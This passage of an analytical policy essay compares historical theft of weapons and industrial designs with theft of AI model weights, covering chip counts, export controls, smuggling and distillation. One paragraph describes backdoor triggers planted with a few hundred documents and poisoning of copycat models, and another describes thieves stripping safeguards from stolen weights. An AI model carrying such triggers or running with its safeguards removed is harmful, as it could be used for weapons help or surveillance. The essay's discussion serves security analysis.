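Uranium in 1945 seemed to fit this condition better than anything else in the table, but the Soviets found enough within a few years. The Anglo-American trust controlled almost all the known ore, and the Soviet Union had started the war with no promising deposits and no significant means of extracting ore, according to Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters*. A few suppliers can therefore maintain a shortage only if others cannot join them. Finding new ore is much easier than learning to build a precision machine, so a monopoly based on skill should last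 longer than one based on known deposits.

A shortage also matters less when there is a substitute. The Soviets used graphite when they could not get heavy water, China flew its J-20 fighters with older engines for about eight years, and Iran kept using its inferior centrifuge. Fissile material has no substitute, but the Soviet Union made its own in four years. Soviet computer designers found a substitute for the fast chips they lacked, but the machines that used it barely worked. A government that hopes to maintain a shortage therefore needs to know whether the thief could make the missing item and how good the substitutes are.

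Low priority can prolong a shortage that a determined government would overcome. The Soviet bomb project moved slowly during the war, when, as The New York Review of Books notes, it was not a crash programme. Uranium became much less of a problem once Stalin gave the project unlimited money. Iran assigned only three researchers to its centrifuge programme for the first six years. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Gaddafi wanted the bomb mainly as a hedge. According to a summary by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, she argues that Iraq and Libya both failed because neither leader made the bomb his top priority.

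But Iraq also shows that a leader's determination can achieve little alone. Saddam Hussein became more determined to get a bomb after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in 1985 his scientists promised him a breakthrough by 1990. By 1987 they knew they would miss that date, but nobody was willing to tell him. The programme improved after his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took charge and bought equipment in Germany. Braut-Hegghammer believes Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, so a war stopped the programme as its shortages were easing. East Germany gave its megabit chip the highest priority and billions of marks, and still could not make it in quantity at a reasonable cost. Slater's mill had no priority from the American government, but a merchant's money and a few local craftsmen were enough to start it.

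Copying is harder when a technology advances quickly, because the product may be out of date by the time the factories are ready. This was the main problem with the Soviet-bloc computers. The Tu-4 was also nearly obsolete when it flew, but it was still useful against Western Europe. An old design is the greatest disadvantage when the copier has to compete with the latest designs, as East German machine-tool exporters had to.

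Many shortages get worse when a country needs a large number of units. According to the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2013), the first Soviet production reactor produced about 10 kilograms of plutonium in its first campaign, which lasted about 100 days. The American bomb that the Soviets copied used about six kilograms. A hundred such bombs would have needed sixty campaigns, or more than sixteen years without pauses, so the Soviets had to build more reactors and run them harder. But large numbers are less of an obstacle when each unit is a copy of the last. Iran, for example, expanded quickly after its first centrifuge cascade.

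The Soviet-bloc computers met all these conditions except low priority, and their shortage lasted for decades. No single condition was enough in the other cases. Libya's failure also points to a prior condition, whether the thief has people who can use the scarce item. Libya might have done little better even if every rotor had arrived on time.

### Delay and denial

A shortage delays a thief who gets the capability later but still in time to use it as intended, and denies it to one who gets it too late or never. Iran's long wait for a working cascade was a delay, since it had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, while Libya was denied the capability.

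The difference depends partly on how long the product stays useful. If it stays useful for U years after the leader introduces it, and the copy arrives L years after the original, the copier gets U − L useful years, or none if L is longer. IBM replaced System/360 after six years and the first Soviet copy took seven, so a customer who needed a current machine got nothing from it. A ministry that only wanted to run its payroll could still use the copy for many years. An atomic bomb stays useful for at least several decades, so even a long delay rarely denies the copier a useful weapon.

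A delay can also become permanent if the thief's aims change in the meantime. The embargo of 1992 held up Libya's first large order from Khan, and during the rest of that decade officials who wanted better relations with the West gained influence over Gaddafi. The embargo contributed to this, because the economic damage from sanctions strengthened their case. But it probably did not prevent a Libyan bomb in the 1990s, since Libya didn't have the staff to run what it had ordered. By contrast, the delay in Pakistan did not change the government's fear of India, so Pakistan kept going until it succeeded.

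Governments that restrict supplies therefore gain time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. The American effort to deprive Stalin of uranium may have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two. It could have prevented the bomb only if something else had stopped the Soviet project before the new mines opened.

### Limits of the comparison

The table probably makes shortages look easier to overcome than they usually are, because historians choose cases that left something to study. A copied bomber or a nuclear test leaves records and witnesses, while a box of drawings that nobody could use may leave nothing. Outsiders know so much about Libya's programme only because Gaddafi let inspectors in. If he had quietly let it die, it would probably appear in few histories, and there may be similar failures that nobody has counted.

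The record is also biased in the other direction, because a country that used a stolen design successfully and kept the theft secret would appear to have made its quick progress on its own. This bias is probably the smaller of the two for large weapons programmes, which attract intense scrutiny, but it could be large in civilian industry, where companies often don't know what they have lost.

Nobody can observe how much time a theft saved, even where the archives are open. The Carnegie Corporation reports that David Holloway, a leading expert on the Soviet programme, believes stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from it. The years in the table are firmer because they count time that actually passed, but they depend on the starting date. The first Soviet bomb came four years after Fuchs's detailed description reached Moscow in 1945, and eight years after the arrival in 1941 of the British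 report that first set out the size of a uranium bomb.

Eight rows are too few to separate the effects of five or six conditions, and the rows are not independent. Khan supplied the centrifuge designs in three of them, and the Soviet government directed the copying in two and dominated another. A single decision, such as Khan's choice to sell an outdated machine, affects more than one row.

Most of the cases are military, and governments will pay for weapons that no company could afford to make. Shortages probably do more to stop thieves who have to sell the product at a profit, as the American mills had to before the embargo raised prices. Only two civilian cases in the comparison can test this.

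A better sample would come from lists that the collectors made before the outcomes were known, such as the Soviet commission's yearly requests or the Stasi's database. A historian could pick designs from these lists at random, trace whether each one reached production, and record what the engineers lacked when they abandoned one. The Soviet ministries reported that most projects using Western technology saved no research time, so a fair sample would probably contain many more disappointments than the table does.

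## How stolen AI weights differ from stolen blueprints

Libya had drawings, thousands of centrifuge parts and a warhead design, but almost no equipment it could run. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has a working product as soon as he has chips to run it on. Some politicians and researchers think a single theft could wipe out a country's lead. Others think a state with few chips, or with good models of its own, would gain little.

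### Two views of a stolen model

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their models' weights. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters story, Khanna thinks that if China stole the weights of an advanced model, it could erase the American lead with one click. He also thinks that a theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger all of humanity. In April, Republican Senator Jim Banks had asked nine companies whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to Sen. Banks's office (2026).

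*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that a country with stolen weights gets the model's abilities without doing the research and could "erase potentially years of technological advantage". *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, makes a narrower claim about models that companies are still testing or using only internally. It mainly warns that China would use them for military and cyber operations and to speed up its own AI research.

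In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an essay he calls hastily written, Dave Banerjee doubts several of the motives a thief might have. He argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. It could sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but they would be worth much less if open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only a couple of months behind. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. He thinks the best reason to steal a model is that it speeds up AI research and its developer has not released it.

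Other sceptics focus on chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues against focusing on whether Chinese models match American ones, because compute determines how many AI "workers" a country can run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly proposes compute as the main measure of the competition. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, doubts that a lead of three to six months matters much. He thinks how quickly companies prepare to use AI may matter more than who has the best model. A law firm, for example, has to get its clients' consent and protect their data before AI can work on their files.

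Khanna and RAND disagree partly because they are counting different things. Khanna is concerned with when China would have an equal model, and RAND with how much work China could get out of it. The distinction between a first unit and a production rate also applied to atomic bombs, but the first unit is much easier to get with AI.

### An exact copy

According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, weights hold a developer's whole investment "in a compact, executable form". Tupolev's teams needed 40,000 drawings to describe the B-29, and Soviet factories still could not match the thickness of its skin. A copied weights file, by contrast, is identical to the original, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

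Copying can also be quick. A model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up two terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying that file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. At a hundredth of that speed, which would be easier to hide, it takes about eighteen days. The hackers who raided the Pentagon's servers between 2007 and 2011 took about 25 times as much data.

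A blueprint can stay in the design office, but weights have to be wherever the model runs. *CloakLM* points out that companies serve their models from rented chips, shared data centres and scattered sites, and that the weight file stays the same through millions of requests. The more customers a company serves, the more places there are to steal from. The United States ran a similar risk with the B-29, which it could not use against Japan without flying it near Soviet territory.

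OpenAI and Anthropic may not be ready for an attack by a determined government. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that both companies were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. RAND designed the highest level to withstand the most capable states. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report.

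An exact copy includes any trap in the original. Lohn notes that researchers have planted hidden triggers in models with as few as 250 documents. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret passphrase, then use the passphrase to check whether a suspicious service is running the stolen file. Lohn also says leaked Anthropic code contained a subroutine for poisoning models built to copy its product. The CIA's doctored chips worked on the same principle in the 1980s. A thief can test a model for months without finding a trigger, so a cautious government might hesitate to use stolen weights in its weapons or power grid.

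A thief can remove a model's safeguards more easily than its traps. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary could remove the limits on what a model will do and pass on an unrestricted version. The thief could then use it for purposes the developer prohibits, such as help with weapons or mass surveillance.

The file may also need some work before it runs. The thief has to know how the parameters fit together, which could be easy or hard to work out. A commenter on Banerjee's essay points out that some file formats describe the model's structure while others hold little more than a list of numbers. The thief also needs software that spreads the model across many chips. Soviet engineers had a similar problem with IBM's microcode, which was almost useless on their circuits. RAND says Chinese suppliers cannot yet match Nvidia's software and networking. But a thief with Nvidia chips and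 competent engineers would probably need weeks rather than the two years Tupolev took, especially if the thief had also stolen the developer's code for running the model.

### How many chips it takes

The number of chips needed to hold one copy of a model is

n = (P × b) ÷ m

where P is the number of parameters, b is the number of bytes each one occupies and m is the memory of one chip. For two trillion parameters at one byte each and chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, n is 2,000 ÷ 80, or 25 chips. Chips with 192 gigabytes would cut that to eleven. Storing the parameters less precisely, at half a byte each, would cut the 25 chips to 13, at some cost in quality.

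Models of this size already exist. The Beijing company Moonshot says its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to HaystackID's *doordash ai inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. At one byte per parameter, it would need 35 of the same chips. Less capable models need far fewer. Stanford REAP's *China’s AI Heist* says that capable models, which until recently ran only in giant data centres, are now moving onto laptops and phones.

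Twenty-five chips have only enough memory to hold the weights. Running the model takes more memory for each task, to keep track of what it has read and written so far. If the thief uses four servers with eight chips each, the 32 chips have 2,560 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 560 for tasks once the weights are loaded. Assuming each task needs ten gigabytes, the chips have enough memory for 56 tasks at once. The actual amount per task depends on the model's design and the length of the task, and the chips may be too slow to run all 56 at a useful speed.

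Suppose the thief wants to offer the model to ten million people, and one in twenty is waiting for an answer at the busiest moment. Serving those 500,000 tasks at once would take about 8,900 sets, or 286,000 chips. If better engineering reduced the memory per task to one gigabyte, the service would still need about 29,000 chips. Ten million people is a small audience for a chatbot. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

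The table sets these scales beside the historical cases they most resemble.

| Use of the stolen model | Chips with 80 GB of memory | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| One set, for up to 56 tasks at once | 32 | China's finished Tu-4s |
| A hundred sets, for up to 5,600 tasks at once | 3,200 | A small centrifuge plant |
| A service for ten million people | 29,000 to 286,000 | Soviet-bloc mainframes |

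One running copy of a stolen model would be useful at once but would teach its owner little, as with China's Tu-4 bombers. A hundred copies, running on a few thousand chips, could support a military or intelligence agency but not a national chatbot, much as a centrifuge plant can supply a few bombs but not a power industry. A country that had the weights but too few chips for a national chatbot would be in the position of the Soviet-bloc computer designers, who had the right architecture but not the chips.

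To use stolen centrifuge designs, Pakistan had to build a plant specially for enrichment. A chip that runs one AI model can usually run another, so a thief who already owns a data centre can use stolen weights without building anything. He does have to take the chips away from other work. If they were already running a good model of his own, he gains only the difference in quality between the two models.

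### What a few copies can do

Finding flaws in software is the best example of work that does not need millions of users. A single undiscovered flaw in a widely used program can let an attacker into many networks. Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, says that leading AI models are starting to give a tactical advantage in this work. Last year the AI company XBow found more flaws than any human on a leaderboard for people who report them for rewards. China also has a further reason to steal Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic has kept it out of general release, so Lohn thinks China would have to steal it to learn what it can do.

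A working attack may not need many chips either. In one campaign Lohn describes, a Chinese attacker linked about twenty AI models, each with a different job, to attack real organisations. On the assumptions above, one set of 32 chips could do all twenty jobs at once, with room for 36 more. The attacker used Anthropic's own models and old techniques. Lohn thinks the danger that AI will greatly strengthen Chinese hacking is so far more hypothetical than real.

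Hackers already use model weights that they can get for free. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and change their settings, and because no company can cut them off. These attacks show that a small group can make use of weights. But since free models are already available, a thief would gain only the capabilities that those models lack.

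That margin may be growing. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of their recent models, after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Public models may therefore get worse at finding flaws while the best private ones improve. The Chinese government may not lose much, since it can probably ask its own companies for the full versions, which smaller states and criminal groups cannot do.

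A thief who can run only a few copies of a stolen model also competes with the company that trained it, which can search its own customers' software with thousands of sets of chips and may find the same flaws first. But Lohn says the hard part is getting repairs into real systems, some of which nobody can easily shut down, and attackers can study a published repair to learn about the flaw it fixes. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired flaws that their models have found, and a spy who stole such a list would not need chips to run a model.

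Governments probably have the most to gain from a small number of copies. Khanna worries more about non-state groups, with some reason, because many organisations that could never build an enrichment plant could obtain 32 chips. Stealing the weights is harder for them than getting the chips. Banerjee thinks weaker groups could do it only if conditions shifted greatly in favour of attackers, and that hostile states would then be the greater danger anyway.

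### How quickly weights age

An atomic bomb built from a 1945 design was still a terrible weapon in 1955, but a leading AI model loses its advantage much sooner because rivals catch up. 80,000 Hours reported in late 2026 that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier. Lohn put the usual gap at about half a year.

A simple formula shows what this means for a thief. Suppose his own best models reach the level of a new American model G months after its developer finishes it. He steals the model T months after that date and needs d months to get it running. He then has it

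G − T − d

months earlier than he would have had an equal one of his own. If G is six and a half months, T is three and d is half a month, the theft saves three months. If he steals the model on the day it is finished, it saves six. If he takes longer than six months to find and copy the file, he gains nothing.

On these figures, the claim in *AI Security Priorities* that a theft could erase years is too strong for China. It could be right about a country much further behind, but such a country can now download Chinese weights. Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, eleven days after announcing the model. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee says that such Chinese models perform nearly as well as the best models and that American businesses use them widely. As long as companies keep publishing weights of this quality,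 almost any state with chips is only months behind.

G could change. Test scores compare models that outsiders can try, so they may understate how far ahead a company's unreleased models are. Open weights may also become scarcer. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without them, and the draft Chinese rules could limit the use abroad of models that officials consider "world-leading". Chris McGuire, who worked on the American chip restrictions in the Biden White House, told Mallaby that if the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months, China could not make up for it by putting its AI to work faster. A lead that size would also make a stolen model much more valuable, because stealing it would save more than a year.

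Stealing a model's weights can erase the developer's lead once, but the developer will finish a better model within months, so a thief who wants to stay level has to steal again. Companies would tighten their security after discovering a theft, and Banerjee suggests that attackers might get only one chance, though he would not be surprised if they got many. The Soviet Union had a continuing supply of stolen designs from Line X until Vetrov's list ruined the operation in Western Europe.

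A spy agency that uses a stolen model to break into a foreign ministry may keep that access long after the model is out of date. For uses like this, a model could be worth stealing even if it stays current for only three months.

### Running a model and training the next one

Banerjee argues that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how to train it. They don't show the developer's training data, its failed experiments or the order of its training steps. In the Soviet case, this would be like Kurchatov receiving a finished bomb but no account of the reactors. Banerjee makes an exception for models that have learned from their developer's internal documents, since a thief could question such a model about them. A commenter on his essay doubts that current models know such secrets, but thinks the weights might reveal something about the training data.

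A thief learns less from stolen weights than from most stolen designs, because nobody has to understand weights to run them. Soviet factories, by contrast, learned a great deal from copying the B-29. A thief who relied on stolen weights might never develop researchers who could train a model, and would be in trouble when the supply stopped.

On the other hand, a stolen model can do research, which no bomber or centrifuge could. Banerjee imagines a future model that speeds up AI research fivefold and that OpenAI uses only internally. A lagging country that stole it might be able to overtake the leader. The Cipher Brief raises the same concern about models that companies build to automate AI research.

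How much such a model would help depends on what limits the research. Suppose a new model takes ten months, six of them spent on thinking and writing code and four on running experiments and training. If the stolen model makes only the first part five times as fast, the project still takes 5.2 months, because experiments and training need the same four months of chip time. The whole project is then less than twice as fast. The thief would also have to run many copies of the stolen model as researchers, which would take chips away from training. Both limits matter more to a country that is short of chips.

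Banerjee offers the fivefold figure as an illustration, not a measurement. If such a model exists, though, the sceptics' objections about prices and open-weight rivals are weak, because its thief would not need to sell anything and no free model could do the same work.

### Know-how that machines can read

The rest of the argument against theft depends on tacit knowledge. Lohn thinks this barrier is weakening as companies and governments write down their know-how for AI agents. Some people even record every conversation they have with an AI system, word for word, in organised archives that Lohn says are easy to steal.

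If the thousands of engineers on a project such as the F-35 had spent years explaining their work to AI agents, a thief might find much of what no single defector could bring on the same few servers. These records might include small repairs, warnings to new staff and the reasons for rejecting an earlier design, which seldom appear in finished drawings. Such records would have made the job much easier for the Americans who had to remake Fogbank.

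Better records could also make stolen material easier to use. Soviet spying was held back because researchers used only a small part of the material that spies collected. An AI system could search all of it and answer an engineer's questions about a particular fault. This would make a stolen archive more like an experienced colleague, though the system might give wrong answers with confidence.

AI companies are among the most exposed to theft because so much of their work exists as code and text. Banerjee says that attackers who can steal the weights have probably taken many of the company's research secrets too. A thief who also has the training code, the results of failed experiments and the engineers' conversations has a much better chance of building the model's successor.

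Even a complete archive would leave out some skills that depend on touch or judgement, because the people who have them may not be able to explain them to an agent any better than to an apprentice. Written records also help less where the obstacle is equipment. A thief with ASML's archive might learn how its engineers repair a lithography machine, but would still need the parts.

Lohn gives no example of a thief who has used such records, so his point is still a forecast. The best evidence would be a company that stole another's agent records and got a difficult product working without hiring any of the victim's engineers. Moses Brown could not get his spinning frames working without that kind of help in 1789, and Khan's customers could not do so with his drawings two centuries later.

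## What chip restrictions would do to a thief of AI weights

A thief in China who had copied an American model's weights, and even its engineers' records, would still need chips to run the model. China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, partly because American law restricts sales of the best ones. The shortage would limit a thief who wanted to offer the model to hundreds of millions of people or train its successor, but it would hardly affect a spy agency that needed only a few hundred copies.

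### How short of chips China is

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, says that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of roughly 7:1. Other published ratios range from 5:1 to 50:1, largely because they count different things.

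Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, about a fifth of what Google held. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the American advantage in training compute at about sixteen to one, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The highest ratio, from 80,000 Hours, compares only the AI computing power each country makes, though China gets much of its computing power from abroad. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) cites an older Epoch estimate of five to one, and a RAND estimate of up to ten to one for clusters of high-performance chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on clusters are lower bounds, because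 outsiders can verify few of China's systems.

| Source | What it compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older estimate | Share of world AI compute | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| RAND | High-performance clusters | up to 10 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Compute for training | 16 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | AI computing power each country makes | 50 to 1 |

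A thief would care more about the number of chips they could use. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including rented ones. In April the newsletter ChinaTalk used two methods and got about 2.8 million with each. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made and rented, and a companion article worked backwards from the amount of AI that people in China use.

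The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because the second method assumes that about 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the second estimate anywhere from 5.6 million (at 10 percent) to 1.9 million (at 30 percent). ChinaTalk claims only to be right within a factor of ten.

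### Where the chips come from

Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and they are short of the very fast memory that AI chips need. American rules have banned its sale to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 percent of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, made this year used Chinese-made memory. The rest used stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the 2026 figure at 4 percent, even assuming that Huawei makes two million chips. Memory is therefore a chokepoint, as magnets were for Iran's centrifuges, but it affects a whole industry.

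China could also have more American chips than it does. In January the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the H100, in return for a 25 percent cut, according to the Financial Express. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect the Chinese chip industry. They instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a type that is normally used for games and design and falls just under the export limits.

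Smuggled chips probably made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, the top of which would be most of China's compute. The estimate blends two methods. The first starts from indictments and press reports of chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which add up to almost 300,000, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one handles. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

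As with centrifuge parts, the goods move through front companies and third countries. The largest indictment accuses employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. But enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

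Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules allowed until November 2026. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute, but a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, because the rented chips sit in larger clusters.

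On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence before shipping chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. The rule exempts chips that only run commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video a user sees. That exemption could be large, since the company behind the two biggest sites in Malaysia gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

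ChinaTalk calculates that by the end of 2028, the rule would delay China's most advanced training clusters by a little over a month for every 10% of China's rented compute it stops. Stopping half would delay them by five or six months. The result depends mostly on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain.

### Restricted chips in Chinese models

The best technical evidence that Chinese companies get around the controls came from their models. In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group carried traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia needs a licence to sell these chips to China, and no one has reported that it received one for these companies.

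The method uses the random numbers that fill a model before training. A formula called Philox generates them from a starting value, and the software splits the work among the chip's processor cores, so their arrangement depends on how many cores the chip has. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H100, have 132 cores, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. The researchers recovered these traces and searched for the chip and starting value that would reproduce them.

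The researchers checked the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the match disappeared when they changed the number of cores in the calculation. They also confirmed two of the six results on real Blackwell chips. The only alternative they found was a specially configured AMD chip, which is also restricted. They ruled it out for one model and thought it very unlikely for the rest.

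Even so, the study establishes less than some headlines claimed. The traces identify the kind of chip that produced the starting numbers. This "supports, without proving" the conclusion that the same kind of chip did the training, according to a passage quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The traces cannot show where the chip was, and renting one in Malaysia was legal at the time. The researchers estimated that two of the models were each trained on thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, but said they were not confident in these counts.

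The study also found that models from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu matched the older Hopper chips. The Zhipu result is slightly surprising because Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an audit of popular open models from May 2026, found that Zhipu was the only notable developer to disclose training with Huawei chips. The two studies may have examined different models.

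The chip counts matter most to a thief. If they are even roughly right, several Chinese companies can already gather far more top chips than they would need to run one copy of a stolen model.

### A few hundred agents

Espionage and hacking need the fewest chips. If 32 H100s can run a two-trillion-parameter model on up to 56 tasks at once, the 760 that fall under the November threshold could run almost 1,300 tasks. A cautious spy agency would not load stolen weights onto a foreign company's servers, but it could get the chips at home. Sellers in China, where selling restricted chips is not illegal, told The New York Times in 2024 about orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000.

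Smaller states and criminal groups would have to pay for the hardware. The Financial Express puts the price of a Blackwell cluster at about $70,000 per chip. At that price, 32 chips would cost about $2.2 million, and fewer would be enough because Blackwell chips have more memory. Almost any government could afford that.

The shortage would begin to matter if the attacker wanted to search the world's software for flaws as thoroughly as its developers can. Running a hundred thousand tasks at once would take about 57,000 chips. That is about 1 percent of the chips the Institute for Progress estimates China has, but the government would have to take them from companies that were using them.

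### Millions of users

Serving AI to a mass market takes far more chips, but it is possible for China. In its companion article, ChinaTalk estimated that all the AI that people and companies in China use, including chatbots, video recommendations and surveillance, would keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Because chips sit idle part of the time, serving that demand would take about 431,000.

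Chinese companies could run a stolen model on those chips immediately, but a leading American model would probably need more compute for each answer than the models it replaced. If it needed, for illustration, five times as much, the same service would take more than two million H100-equivalents, most of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. The companies would then have to choose between serving fewer people and giving up much of the compute they use for training. ChinaTalk likewise says of the November rule that even stolen models need compute "at scale" and that the threshold is low enough to catch large services abroad.

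The thief would also struggle to earn back the cost. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A better model might bring in more customers at home, but if the thief sold it abroad, its original developer might recognise it.

Some valuable uses of AI do not need a model this large. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models have reduced the compute Chinese manufacturers need to put AI to work, and that the factories then produce data that competitors lack. Limits on training chips may not prevent that advantage. This weakens the case for chip controls, but it does not make theft more dangerous, because a manufacturer that can do the job with a free model has no reason to want a stolen one.

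### The next model

Training a successor takes the most compute, and the shortage is already affecting it. Zhipu expected to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Reuters reported that the model was late and might slip to early 2027 or later, according to Feng. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. The accounts are anonymous, and companies under pressure from a new rule may exaggerate its effects.

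Developers build a model in two stages. Pre-training gives it general abilities and needs a very large cluster of chips. Post-training refines how it does particular tasks and usually needs a smaller one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Voice of America that limits on rented chips would mainly affect pre-training.

Stolen weights contain the results of both stages of training, so a thief could skip pre-training and use a much smaller cluster to add abilities to the stolen model. Developers already extend their own models this way. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.7-Code on weights from the Hopper generation, with a small part that matched newer chips. A theft would relieve the chip shortage in pre-training, where it is worst, but only for one generation of models. Once the American developer pre-trained a larger model, the thief would need a cluster of comparable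 size or another theft to keep up.

A shortage of chips would also limit how much a stolen model could speed up research. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Chip controls cannot easily prevent a single successful training run, however. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares compute to factory equipment and argues that controls affect a whole industry more than any one training run. The government could give one company enough chips to train a successor to the stolen model if it was willing to leave other companies short, much as Stalin gave the bomb project priority for scarce materials.

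### Distillation as a test

The closest real test of these arguments is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation, industrial espionage and the search for more chips as China's three ways around the compute shortage.

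The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold American advantage in compute should put Chinese models about 13 months behind. The actual gap is about six and a half, and the institute credits distillation with closing roughly half of it. 80,000 Hours says this is worth four times as many chips. The numbers fit a simple rule:

L = 3.25 × log₂ r

where L is the lag in months and r is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Sixteen is four doublings, which gives 13 months. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to two doublings, or a ratio of four to one, so a company that closes half the gap is doing as well as it would with four times the chips. On the same rule, stealing the newest model on the day its developer finished it would be worth a further factor of four until the next one appeared.

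The result depends heavily on the ratio r, which nobody knows well. If r were eight to one, for example because smugglers had moved more chips than anyone noticed, the expected lag would be just under ten months. Distillation would then have to account for only about three months instead of six and a half.

The explanation may also give distillation too much credit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. It attributes the difference to "drafting", a cycling term for riding in the leader's slipstream. This includes distillation, but Chinese laboratories also copy methods that American companies have already proved, buy the same training material more cheaply, read published research and perhaps receive stolen secrets.

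Epoch AI's record supports a gap of about this size. It shows that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The average does not isolate the effect of distillation. By late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported estimates that the gap could grow to nine months as American companies made distillation harder and the November rule took effect.

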